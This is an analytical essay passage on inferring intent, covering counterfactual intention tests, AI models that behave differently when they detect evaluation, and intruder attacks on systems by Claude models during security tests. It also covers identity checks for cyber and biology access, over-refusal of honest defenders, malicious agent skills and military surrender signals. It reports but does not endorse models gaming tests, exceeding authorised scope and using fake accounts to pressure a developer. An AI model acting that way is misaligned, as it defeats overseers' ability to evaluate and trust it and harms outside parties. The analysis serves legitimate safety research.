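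### Changing the outcome to find the reason

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention by what an agent would do if things were different. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would no longer need that action once another was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

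In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the garage is worth 20 to Bob and the insurance pays 50, the fire gains him 30. If the insurance paid out without a fire, he would gain 50 by doing nothing, so he would not burn the garage. He therefore intends to collect the money. If Alice's car was going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still gain him 0 and he would still light the fire, so destroying the car is a side effect he foresees but does not intend.

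The same test applies to steps toward a goal. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it wouldn't resist if staying on were already certain. When an agent has several reasons, none of them sufficient alone, Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that would make the action unnecessary if all of them were already certain.

An observer can also learn about an agent's goals by changing its situation. Suppose a shopper and a bomber drive to the same market every week and behave identically on the way, so that someone watching the road cannot tell them apart. If a free delivery guarantees that the shopping will arrive, the shopper stays at home but the bomber still comes, which shows that the bomber's reason for the trip was not shopping.

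Ward and colleagues apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the right-hand end of each level. Other researchers had trained an agent that appeared to go for the coin. When the coin was placed directly in front of it, the agent still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it. On the original levels, both agents ran to the right and reached the coin.

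The test also seems to work on GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. Once the user said an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

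In a less clear case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the name may have shifted the model's priorities from being helpful to avoiding harm. The added sentence was supposed to change only the user's knowledge, but it probably changed something else as well.

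Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test identifies exactly what an agent intends if the agent responds to every change in the best possible way and switches behaviour only when it gains by switching. The observer and the agent must also share the same picture of what causes what. If they don't, the observer can misjudge an intention even when the outcome is clear. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to kill his uncle when he nervously loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend this death, even though he wanted his uncle dead.

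An AI model's beliefs can matter in the same way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, break-ins that look the same could differ in intent. A model that believed what it was told did not intend to break into a real company, while one that had noticed the mistake and carried on may well have.

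### Models that behave differently under test

A bomber who guesses why the free shopping has arrived can defeat the delivery test by staying at home that week and coming the next. AI developers face the same difficulty when they test whether a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims they intended. They watch its behaviour in tests and hope it will behave the same way in use.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as a question of identifiability. It calls a model evaluation-aware if the model's behaviour depends on any information about whether it is being tested. The dependence may be strategic, or the model may have learned to rely on features that tests happen to share, so the term does not imply knowledge of being tested. Normative indistinguishability arises when two hypotheses about a model's alignment predict the same distribution of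 test results. This is behavioural indistinguishability applied to a model's aims, with the test as the period of observation.

The theorem assumes that evaluators see behaviour in only a finite set of situations, that models can make their behaviour depend on signs of a test, and that there are at least two hypotheses under which a model behaves identically in the tests but differently elsewhere. No test of this kind can distinguish between these hypotheses. The probability of any test record is a product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the model's responses, and every factor is the same under both hypotheses. A passing result is therefore equally probable under both.

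The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The proof doesn't strictly need evaluation awareness either, because even a model that never notices a test could misbehave in a situation that no test covered. But awareness explains why more testing may not help. Evaluators might find an unaware model's bad behaviour by trying more situations, whereas an aware model can behave well in every situation that looks like a test.

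Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. In the tests, guardrails always surround the safe bridge. One agent avoids lava everywhere. The other follows the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In a second setting, which had guardrails only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

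A further result in the paper is more encouraging. It limits how far behaviour in tests and in use can differ on average, as measured by total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV} \leq \sqrt{2I}$$

Let *I* be the information, in nats, that a model's surroundings give it about whether it is being tested. If *I* is zero, the model must behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use. If *I* is 0.005, the distance between its behaviour in the two settings is at most 0.1. Evaluators can therefore learn more by making tests resemble ordinary use.

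But a model's behaviour can be disastrous even when the distance is small. If a model behaved perfectly in tests and betrayed its user in one real conversation in 1,000, the distance would be at most 0.001. To rule that out with this bound, the tests would have to reveal less than one two-millionth of a unit of information. A rare chance to do serious damage could easily reveal more than that if it exists only in real use.

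To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, to give one of two harmless labels depending on whether a message announced a test. On new prompts, the model gave the right label every time, whether or not a test was announced. Anyone who saw only the announced tests would have had no sign of the second behaviour.

When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. Santos-Grueiro interprets this as a change of policy in about 84% of cases. "Breakdown" seems a better description, because two-thirds of all the responses contained no valid label. The rewording showed that something was wrong with the model, but barely exposed its other behaviour. The model never gave the label meant for real use after a reworded test announcement, and gave it only once in 1,440 cases after a reworded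 announcement of real use.

The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary model can have two policies, one of which a fixed test doesn't reveal. It doesn't show that models develop hostile policies on their own, or that they can recognise an unannounced test.

### What tests still rule out

One objection is that the theorem allows models to be almost arbitrarily flexible. Santos-Grueiro accepts that simpler systems, such as those that can't use context, might be identifiable. Large language models are unlikely to qualify for this exception because they adapt to context very well. But a model's capacity to represent a policy is not evidence that it has learned that policy.

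Knowing how a model was trained can therefore help developers narrow the possibilities. A model that behaves well only in tests needs two policies and a way of choosing between them, whereas one that behaves well everywhere needs just one. Training may favour the single policy because it is simpler. Santos-Grueiro replies that standard methods and about 1,500 examples were enough to create a model that switches between policies. This shows that training can produce such a model, but because the examples rewarded switching directly, they are weak evidence of how often it would arise unintentionally.

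Tests can also help rule out open misalignment, even if they can't rule out misbehaviour that occurs only outside tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gives a new model a 90% chance of being aligned, a 9% chance of being openly misaligned and a 1% chance of misbehaving only outside tests. If the tests catch every openly misaligned model, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 90/91, or about 99%. The remaining 1.1% is the chance of hidden misalignment, and repeating the tests won't reduce it. If the developer had started with an 81% chance of alignment and a 10% chance of hidden misalignment, the same result would leave an 11% chance of hidden misalignment.

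As with base rates at the checkpoint, the difference comes from what the developer believed beforehand, and that belief needs its own evidence. Santos-Grueiro says that testing remains indispensable and that good behaviour doesn't imply deception. But passing a test doesn't prove how a model will behave everywhere.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Two models that give identical answers may compute them differently. If one of them checks for signs of a test before it responds, researchers may be able to see that check even when it doesn't affect the answer. Santos-Grueiro shows that internal access can separate hypotheses that no amount of behaviour in the same tests could, provided that the internal activity would differ between them.

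Someone must still work out what the patterns mean. A model may represent the fact that it is being tested without acting on it, just as a driver who is already under the limit may notice a speed camera without slowing down. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects lasting alignment rather than a superficial habit. Researchers could train a detector on models whose aims are known, but most of those models have been instructed or trained to misbehave, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda doubt that such models are deceptive in the relevant sense.

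Internal access might also make the inverted agent easier to interpret. If researchers found a number inside a model that it always made as small as possible, they would probably call the number a cost that the model minimises competently, rather than a reward that it hopelessly fails to maximise. This choice is sensible, but it is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. It is much safer when researchers can see the number and how the model uses it than when they have to guess at both from behaviour.

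### How far the evidence on current models goes

A dispute over Anthropic's recent models illustrates these ambiguities. In a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

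Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is improved training, and the other is that the newer models were more aware of being tested. Either would lead to better behaviour in the test, so investigators need other evidence to decide between them, such as signs of awareness in the models' internal activity or how the models behave when they don't think they are being tested.

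Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Besides test results, part of the argument rests on experience with earlier models, on training processes that Anthropic designed to be adversarial, and on the training that the current models received. This is the kind of prior knowledge that could narrow Santos-Grueiro's set. For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, which is closer to the case of the lava-crossing agent, the report argues only that the expected harm is low, not that such misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

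Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

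The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so Jurkovic and colleagues could not check the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

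Their conclusion depends more on the models' abilities than on their aims. Evaluators can usually measure abilities more directly, although a model might hide some of them. But the reassurance lasts only while the models remain too limited to cause a catastrophe. For a more capable model, Anthropic would need much better evidence about its aims.

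## Can an AI provider tell a malicious user from an honest one?

AI developers have to judge their users' aims as well as their models'. A request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or from someone who wants to break into a system that runs it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses this example to explain why cybersecurity requests are dual-use, meaning that the same help can serve defence or attack. A filter that uses only the text must treat both senders alike, because their words are the same. Someone can also split a harmful task into several requests that each look harmless.

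Filters strict enough to stop intruders also block honest testers. Many defenders have run into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

### What an intent label measures

To train or test a filter, someone has to decide which examples count as malicious. Much of the recent work concerns skills, which are add-ons for AI agents made up of written instructions and often program code. A malicious skill can steal passwords or take control of the agent. In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 182,699 records from 13 public collections and labelled each by what its source claimed about intent.

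| Label | Records | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 142,490 | The source presents the record as safe |
| Uncertain | 29,840 | Something looks suspicious, but the evidence is too weak for a firmer label |
| Malicious | 8,779 | The source supports a claim of intentionally malicious or unauthorised behaviour |
| Vulnerable | 1,451 | The skill has a security weakness, without enough evidence of malice |
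| Harmful or dual-use | 139 | The case could help someone do harm, but is not treated as intentionally malicious |

Automated scanners supplied the evidence for about 93% of the records. In one collection, Wang and colleagues classed some skills as uncertain because the only evidence against them was that a scanner had labelled them "malicious". For nearly half of the malicious skills that qualified for their benchmark, researchers knew the attack was there because they had built it themselves. Most of the rest were labelled using both human judgement and a record of what the skill did when it ran. This is good evidence of harmful behaviour, but it is evidence of intent only if nobody would write such a skill by accident.

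The final benchmark contains 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. It excludes uncertain skills and 34 on which sources disagreed, so it tests detectors on the clearer cases. Even so, on skills from collections it hadn't seen in training, the best of three trained detectors caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. If 1 skill in 100 were malicious, a flagged skill would have about a 1.5% chance of being malicious, only slightly more than the 1% chance for an unexamined skill.

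Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, tried to separate malice from carelessness. They compared what 49,943 skills declared with what their code and instructions did, and looked for mismatches such as an undeclared ability to read passwords. Fixed rules labelled the intent behind just under half of the mismatches analysed, and a language model labelled the rest. Overall, 18.9% were labelled adversarial and 81.1% developer oversight. The 81.1% includes an ambiguous group of 8,004 mismatches, and one category in that group is "insufficient evidence", for cases without enough information to determine intent.

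Wu and colleagues say that a label such as "documentation error" describes the skill, not the developer's state of mind. The same caution applies to the adversarial labels. Under one rule, undeclared use of a password together with an outgoing network connection counts as credential theft. But the analysis doesn't record where the data goes, so a calendar skill that logs in to its own service could get the same label as one that steals passwords. Two people checked a sample of skills for the reported abilities, but nobody validated the intent labels. The 18.9% is therefore better read as the share of mismatches that resemble known attacks.

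Some skills are almost certainly malicious. One was presented as an editor for slide presentations, but a disguised line of code tried every 30 seconds to give an outside computer control of the user's machine. Two language models examined the skill and classified it as safe, and only a fixed rule caught it. The models failed to recognise the attack even though the evidence was in the material they examined.

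Other cases are harder to settle. Wu and colleagues retrieved 56 skills from a public list of 157 malicious ones. They found nothing malicious in 12 of the 56 when they ran and read them, so they set those 12 aside as possibly mislabelled. Wang and colleagues accept all 157 as malicious on strong evidence. Wang and colleagues worked from historical copies, and some developers may have removed the harmful code before Wu and colleagues examined the skills.

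*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) uses "intent" mainly to mean the purpose of the agent that receives a request. For example, analysing a message designed to hijack an AI system is normal work for a security agent, but a travel-planning agent has no reason to follow one. A request that fits the agent's purpose counts as benign. One that doesn't fit is "out-of-scope" if it is innocent and "abusive" if it is a deliberate attempt to repurpose the agent. A request whose explicit aim is an attack is "malicious".

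Copty and colleagues had a language model sort 887 requests into these classes. They scored it by F1, which combines misses and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect classifier. The model averaged 43% when it saw only the request and the surrounding conversation, and 45% when it also saw the company's policies and the agent's settings. The score rose to 79% when a structured summary replaced those documents. The summary was based on the same documents, so most of the improvement probably came from using the available information better.

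A company can write down what its agent is for, so the agent's intended purpose is much easier to establish than a user's intent. But suppose an intruder takes over an employee's account and asks the company's security agent for a list of weaknesses. If the request doesn't reveal an attack, this scheme would class it as benign.

Whether a request is out of scope or abusive depends on what the user means to do. To be sure of the right label, Copty and colleagues chose each label first and had a language model write a request to match. A second model, which was meant to reject requests that gave too little evidence for their label, among others, then rejected 102 of 1,000 candidates. This makes the benchmark cleaner, but it leaves out users whose intent doesn't show in what they write, who are the hardest for a provider to judge.

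### Checking who is asking

A provider can also look for evidence outside the request, which can help where more training on the same text can't. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model, so users who pass stronger identity checks should get access to stronger capabilities. OpenAI's Daybreak scheme now has two levels. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and Daybreak Red adds specialised models for advanced security testing.

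OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, including some for working attacks on software. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the company's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of these requests for ordinary users and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. One prompt asked for a tool to get past the password protection on a Mac and read the browser's stored cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused with or without Blue access.

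These figures show how much the answer now depends on the account. They aren't false-alarm rates, because nobody with an honest or hostile purpose sent the test prompts. OpenAI acknowledges in the same announcement that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, but doesn't say how often. A provider would find this hard to measure, since it seldom learns what a refused user wanted. It could count blocked users who later passed an identity check, but that would leave out everyone who gave up or never qualified.

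Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels. Defense Access is open to individuals, who need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access, for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and a recent report or client reference. The US government helps review applications for the highest level, which covers systems such as power grids. Anthropic prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent" at every level, but a careful attacker can avoid breaking this rule by not stating their intent.

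A certificate or company registration is evidence of good intent, though not proof, because an honest security tester often has one already, while an impostor would have to forge, steal or earn it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people want help with an attack tool and 100 of them are criminals. If the checks admit 60% of the honest people and 5% of the criminals, the provider helps 5,940 honest people and 5 criminals. The share of criminals falls from 1% of those who ask to less than 0.1% of those helped. But the provider turns away 3,960 honest people, about 42 for every criminal it stops.

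Honest people without credentials are the most likely to be among those 3,960. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the checks to those banks make before opening an account, and points out that they rule out anonymous research. Organisations can also fail the checks for reasons unrelated to their own aims. In another October 2026 version of the *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic says it considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police.

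OpenAI wrote in April that it shouldn't "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But it doesn't let individuals apply for Daybreak Red, with some exceptions. It may have good reasons for this limit, but an independent researcher who needs those models can't get access by proving their identity.

Checks also take time. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that Daybreak Blue fixes the problem Hugging Face had when filters blocked its staff during the July break-in. That may be true for companies that already have access. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest level within two days, but Hugging Face's staff needed to understand the attack within hours. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a model ready on their own machines before an attack.

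Even a person's formal status can be hard to verify, although, unlike intent, it is recorded in documents such as passports. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*.

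### Biology

Access to biology is more restricted. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that the company's Fable models block professional biology and drug development, and that it is working with the US government to set up an access programme for life scientists. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to a weaker model, and a deliberate safety margin also blocks some low-risk questions.

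OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe themselves and their planned uses. Since September 2026, the company has also offered a specialised biology model to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The company concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

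To block fewer harmless biology requests, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the rules that define allowed content and retrained its filter to match. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the new version blocks many fewer harmless requests while still generally catching dangerous ones. The harmless requests it stopped blocking must have differed from the dangerous ones in some way that a filter could learn. Retraining can't separate a virologist's question from a bioweapons maker's when the two are word for word the same.

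### Watching accounts over time

A provider can learn more from an account's history than from a single message. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off users because of a pattern of activity. One researcher had reached Claude from an unsupported region through computers in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. Anthropic also said the researchers had tried to obscure the purpose of their work.

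Hiding one's location and purpose is suspicious, but a scientist with a harmless project might do it to get around a regional ban or an overcautious filter. Such concealment seems a good reason to close an account that breaks the rules, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone meant to build a weapon. A shared platform makes intent even harder to judge, because one account's history may combine the work of dozens of people.

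Helton notes that banks learn each customer's normal activity to spot anything unusual. Honest security staff are likely to look unusual in an emergency, when they suddenly submit large numbers of real attack commands. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune that a company can't have its tools "getting your account flagged" during an incident. To allow for emergencies, a provider would have to know that one was under way, and an attacker could falsely claim one.

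Monitoring also requires the provider to keep records. Anthropic requires data retention for its programme but exempts some organisations. Daybreak approval doesn't include an exemption from retention. Defenders' records can be unusually sensitive. Hugging Face ran its own model and saw a benefit in keeping the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials referenced in it, on the company's systems.

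Stolen and resold accounts weaken both identity checks and monitoring. Suppose that in the invented example, 50 of the 95 rejected criminals buy or steal a verified account. Criminals then hold 55 of the 5,945 accounts, or 0.9%, which is almost the same share as before any checks, and they now have a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI bans resale and announced that individual Daybreak accounts would need hardware security keys from September 2026. Anthropic makes organisations replace their access keys at least every seven days. These measures should make theft harder, but they won't stop an approved employee who decides to misuse the model, and whose earlier record may be honest.

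### Removing the dangerous knowledge

A developer can avoid judging users by making the model less capable of harm, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training data.

This approach suits models that people can download, because the developer can't check who is running a copy or watch what they do with it. Anyone with a copy and the missing material could try to train the skills back in, though this would take more effort than writing a misleading request. An attacker could also switch to a model whose developer had removed nothing.

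Removing knowledge of attacks from a model affects honest users as much as criminals. Hugging Face's staff needed a model that could interpret real attack commands, and Delangue told Fortune that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. If developers removed enough of this knowledge to stop an intruder, they might also leave defenders without a model that could help them.

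## Can a hidden intent be made to show itself?

An AI provider can ask a customer for identification to get information that the customer's requests don't contain. An observer can also change the situation so that hostile and harmless people have reason to act differently, as the offer of free delivery did with the shopper and the bomber who drove to the same market.

Such a test works only if the two groups differ in something that affects their response. They may differ in what they lose by complying, since an order to lay down rifles deprives an impostor of a weapon he means to use, but a soldier who wants to give up no longer needs his. They may differ in what they know, since someone who claims to live in a village should be able to name the neighbours. Or they may differ in patience, because a long wait can ruin an attack that depends on timing but only annoys a commuter. None of these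 differences is guaranteed. A bomber may have grown up in the village, and a driver taking a woman in labour to hospital is probably less willing to wait than most bombers.

### Warnings at checkpoints and at sea

Soldiers at a checkpoint typically start with signs and hand signals. If a car keeps coming, they shout, shine a light or laser, show their weapons and fire a warning shot. Then they may shoot at the tyres or engine, and finally at the driver. At sea, a warship's crew will usually hail an approaching boat by radio and use lights, horns and flares before firing across its bow. Armies call this graduated force, or escalation of force. Harmless people get several chances to turn away, so anyone who ignores every warning should be much more likely to be hostile.

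How strongly ignored warnings suggest hostile intent depends on why harmless people ignore them. At the imaginary checkpoint, 100 out of 100,000 drivers are hostile. Suppose that all 100 ignore every warning, and that each of three warnings fails to stop 10% of the harmless drivers who get it. If the failures are independent, only about 100 harmless drivers ignore all three, so about half of the drivers who do so are hostile. Now suppose that another 1% of harmless drivers can't respond to any warning, because their brakes have failed or they are too frightened to think. That adds about 1,000 harmless drivers, and the hostile share falls to about 8%.

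Using different kinds of warning helps more than repeating the same one, because each kind fails for different reasons. A driver with the radio on may miss a shout but see a light, and one who can't read a sign may still understand a barrier. The warning shot seems the riskiest step, because it can make a frightened driver speed up.

General McChrystal's remark about the people shot at Afghan checkpoints leaves out everyone who stopped in time, so it doesn't show that checkpoint warnings are useless.

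Harmless people can miss warnings at sea too. In 1988, the crew of *Vincennes* radioed the Iranian airliner several times before shooting it down. They sent most of the warnings on a military frequency that the airliner's pilots couldn't receive, and the pilots may not have realised that the others were meant for them. The pilots flew on without answering, as an attacking pilot might also have done.

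An order can protect soldiers without revealing anything about intent. If every driver has to stop 100 metres away, get out and walk forward alone, a bomber who obeys can no longer reach the soldiers with the car. But the soldiers still have to judge the drivers who don't obey, and many of those will be harmless.

### Orders during a surrender

Soldiers can use orders in much the same way when they accept a surrender. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, recommend telling enemies to lay down their weapons and then approach slowly. The capturing soldiers keep their guns pointed at them but hold their fire unless they see a hostile act or a sign of one, such as a sudden movement towards a hidden weapon. They then restrain and search their prisoners.

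These orders do little harm to a sincere soldier beyond keeping him in the open longer, but they take away much of an impostor's advantage. In Mosul in 2017, a group of Islamic State fighters offered to surrender but refused when Iraqi forces told them to come out in small groups. According to Jasutis and colleagues, the fighters had been planning a mass suicide attack, which small groups would have made harder. Their refusal didn't prove this, because sincere fighters might also have refused if they feared that the Iraqis would kill them once they were separated.

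Jasutis and colleagues also give a harder example. Forty soldiers leave their weapons 200 metres away and walk towards your trench. At 50 metres, 20 of them start to run. They may be attacking, or fleeing because their own side is shooting at them for giving up. Jasutis and colleagues think it matters whether anyone had told the soldiers not to run, and conclude that the context may suggest a trick, in which case you may attack the 20 who are running.

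The context would have to be very suggestive. The runners have left their rifles behind, and an order not to run is a useful test only if they heard it and have nothing worse to fear. For example, in Jasutis and colleagues' own account of the Malmedy massacre in December 1944, a German officer began shooting at American soldiers who were surrendering. Some panicked and ran, and the Germans shot them for it.

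A badly chosen order can cause the behaviour that soldiers are watching for. Jasutis and colleagues advise against blindfolding prisoners or putting bags over their heads, because prisoners may think they are about to be executed and start to fight.

Another case comes from the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Officers had their guns trained on a group of insurgents, one of whom said they were unarmed. It then emerged that their leader, Tamás Kaszás, had a pistol, and a companion asked him to surrender it. After a heated argument, Kaszás drew the pistol from his coat, and the officer in charge ordered his men to fire. The European Court of Human Rights found that Kaszás had not clearly expressed an intention to surrender, and that he drew the gun "with unknown intentions". He had to draw the pistol whether he meant to hand it over or to shoot. If the officers had told him to keep his hands up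 while someone else took the gun, he would have had no reason to reach for it unless he was hostile.

### Moving the fork in the road

Computer scientists call a general version of this idea goal recognition design. It means changing an environment so that an observer can infer an agent's goal sooner. Keren, Gal and Karpas proposed a measure for it in 2014 called worst-case distinctiveness, or wcd. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines it, for two goals, as the length of the longest sequence of actions that could begin a plan for either one. With more goals, the wcd is the largest such number for any pair:

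$$\mathrm{wcd} = \max_{G \neq G'} \; \big(\text{longest opening shared by a plan for } G \text{ and a plan for } G'\big)$$

This is the largest number of steps an agent can take before its goal must show.

Suppose the roads to a market and an army barracks are the same for six steps and then fork, and the barracks is eight steps from the start. The wcd is six, so soldiers at the barracks know that a driver is coming to them only when the driver is two steps away. If engineers move the fork to step two and keep the roads separate from there, with the barracks still eight steps from the start, the wcd falls to two and the soldiers have six steps' warning. If each step takes ten seconds, they have 60 seconds to react instead of 20.

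A small change to the environment can be enough to make an agent reveal its goal. In an example from *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, an agent on a grid can move up four times before it has to turn left or right towards its goal. When the designer blocks a single move, the agent has to turn immediately. The worst-case distinctiveness (wcd), which is the largest number of moves an agent can make before its goal becomes clear, falls from four to zero.

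Most of this research has assumed that agents take the best route, or nearly the best. People often don't, and a driver who gets lost on the way to the market could look like an attacker. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024) tries to allow for this by training a machine-learning model to predict an environment's wcd for agents that behave in a given way, including badly. It then uses the model to search for improvements within a budget. Experiments with human subjects confirmed that the method can make people's goals easier to recognise. That is encouraging for ordinary drivers, but someone with a hostile plan may study the new layout and adapt to it.

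A hostile designer could use the same mathematics. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* describes goal privacy, in which the designer changes the environment to keep an agent's goal hidden for as long as possible.

Even a perfect layout reveals only where someone is going. A bomber who wants to attack the market takes the same route as the shoppers, so moving the fork to the barracks makes no difference. Guards at the market would need to add a step that affects the bomber differently, such as a search at the entrance.

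### The last deceptive point

A driver willing to take a detour can hide a destination for longer. Masters and Sardina studied this from the deceiver's side in 2017. They define the last deceptive point as the last place on a route where an observer still thinks another destination is at least as likely as the real one. After that point, the real destination seems the most likely to the observer.

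Where this point lies depends on how the observer reasons. A simple observer might compare how far the driver now is from each destination with how far away each was at the start. Suppose that the market and the barracks are both 10 km from the start and 6 km from each other. A bomber drives to the market first and then on towards the barracks. Because the two destinations were equally far away at the start, the observer favours whichever is now closer. The market therefore remains at least as likely until the bomber is halfway between them, 3 km from the barracks, after driving 13 km of a 16 km route. In general, the last deceptive point on a route through the decoy is at a distance from the real target of

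$$d = \frac{D + S_{\text{real}} - S_{\text{decoy}}}{2}$$

where *D* is the distance between the two destinations and the *S* terms are their distances from the start. If the barracks were 12 km from the start instead of 10, the point would be 4 km from the barracks.

The defenders can use this to work out how much warning to expect from a clever attacker. At 60 km/h, 3 km gives them three minutes. A real sentry might become suspicious earlier, because few shoppers drive straight through a market and out the other side. But the bomber could avoid this by parking, buying some bread and then driving on, which would take a few minutes.

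### Surrender beacons

Both sides could also agree in advance on a signal with only one meaning. Even the white flag has more than one. Jasutis and colleagues explain that it traditionally expresses a wish to negotiate, although some states also accept it as a sign of surrender. At Goose Green, during the Falklands War of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag. A British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they took to be a surrender, and enemy fire killed them. What happened is still disputed, but apparently one group of Argentines was trying to surrender and another wasn't.

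Sparrow considers giving every military unit an electronic beacon that could send an internationally agreed surrender signal on a set frequency. An autonomous weapon could then detect the signal instead of having to interpret raised hands or the angle of a tank's turret. Sparrow finds this plausible for aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, where a beacon would also make it easier to surrender to human forces. It is harder to imagine every infantry unit carrying one, and Sparrow calls it "wildly implausible" that militias and insurgents could afford them, though their enemies would still have a duty to recognise their surrender.

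The beacons would also solve the problem of recognising surrender only if they were the only accepted way to surrender, because otherwise the weapon would still have to recognise raised hands. But under that rule, a soldier whose beacon was lost or broken would have no way to surrender to a machine. Sparrow thinks people could reasonably disagree about whether this would be acceptable. The law forbids ordering that there be no survivors, but no policy can guarantee that every attempt to surrender succeeds.

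The duty to protect people who clearly surrender seems a strong reason to let a beacon add to the existing signals of surrender but not replace them. An army would then still need a machine or a person to recognise raised hands.

A beacon also does little to show that a surrender is sincere. It is easier to detect than raised hands but also easier to fake, because a soldier can switch it on while still holding a rifle. Judging by the earlier signalling game, impostors would probably use it whenever they expected it to work.

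### Emblems that a weapon can read

Some proposals apply the same idea to hospitals and medics. The operators of a long-range weapon may never see the red cross on a roof near the target, so the weapon would have to detect it. In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) suggest that a hospital send out a radar signal. An approaching weapon would use that signal and GPS to locate the source, check the position against a database of protected sites, and send a radio query to a tag at the hospital. If the tag answered, the weapon would have to abandon its attack and leave the area.

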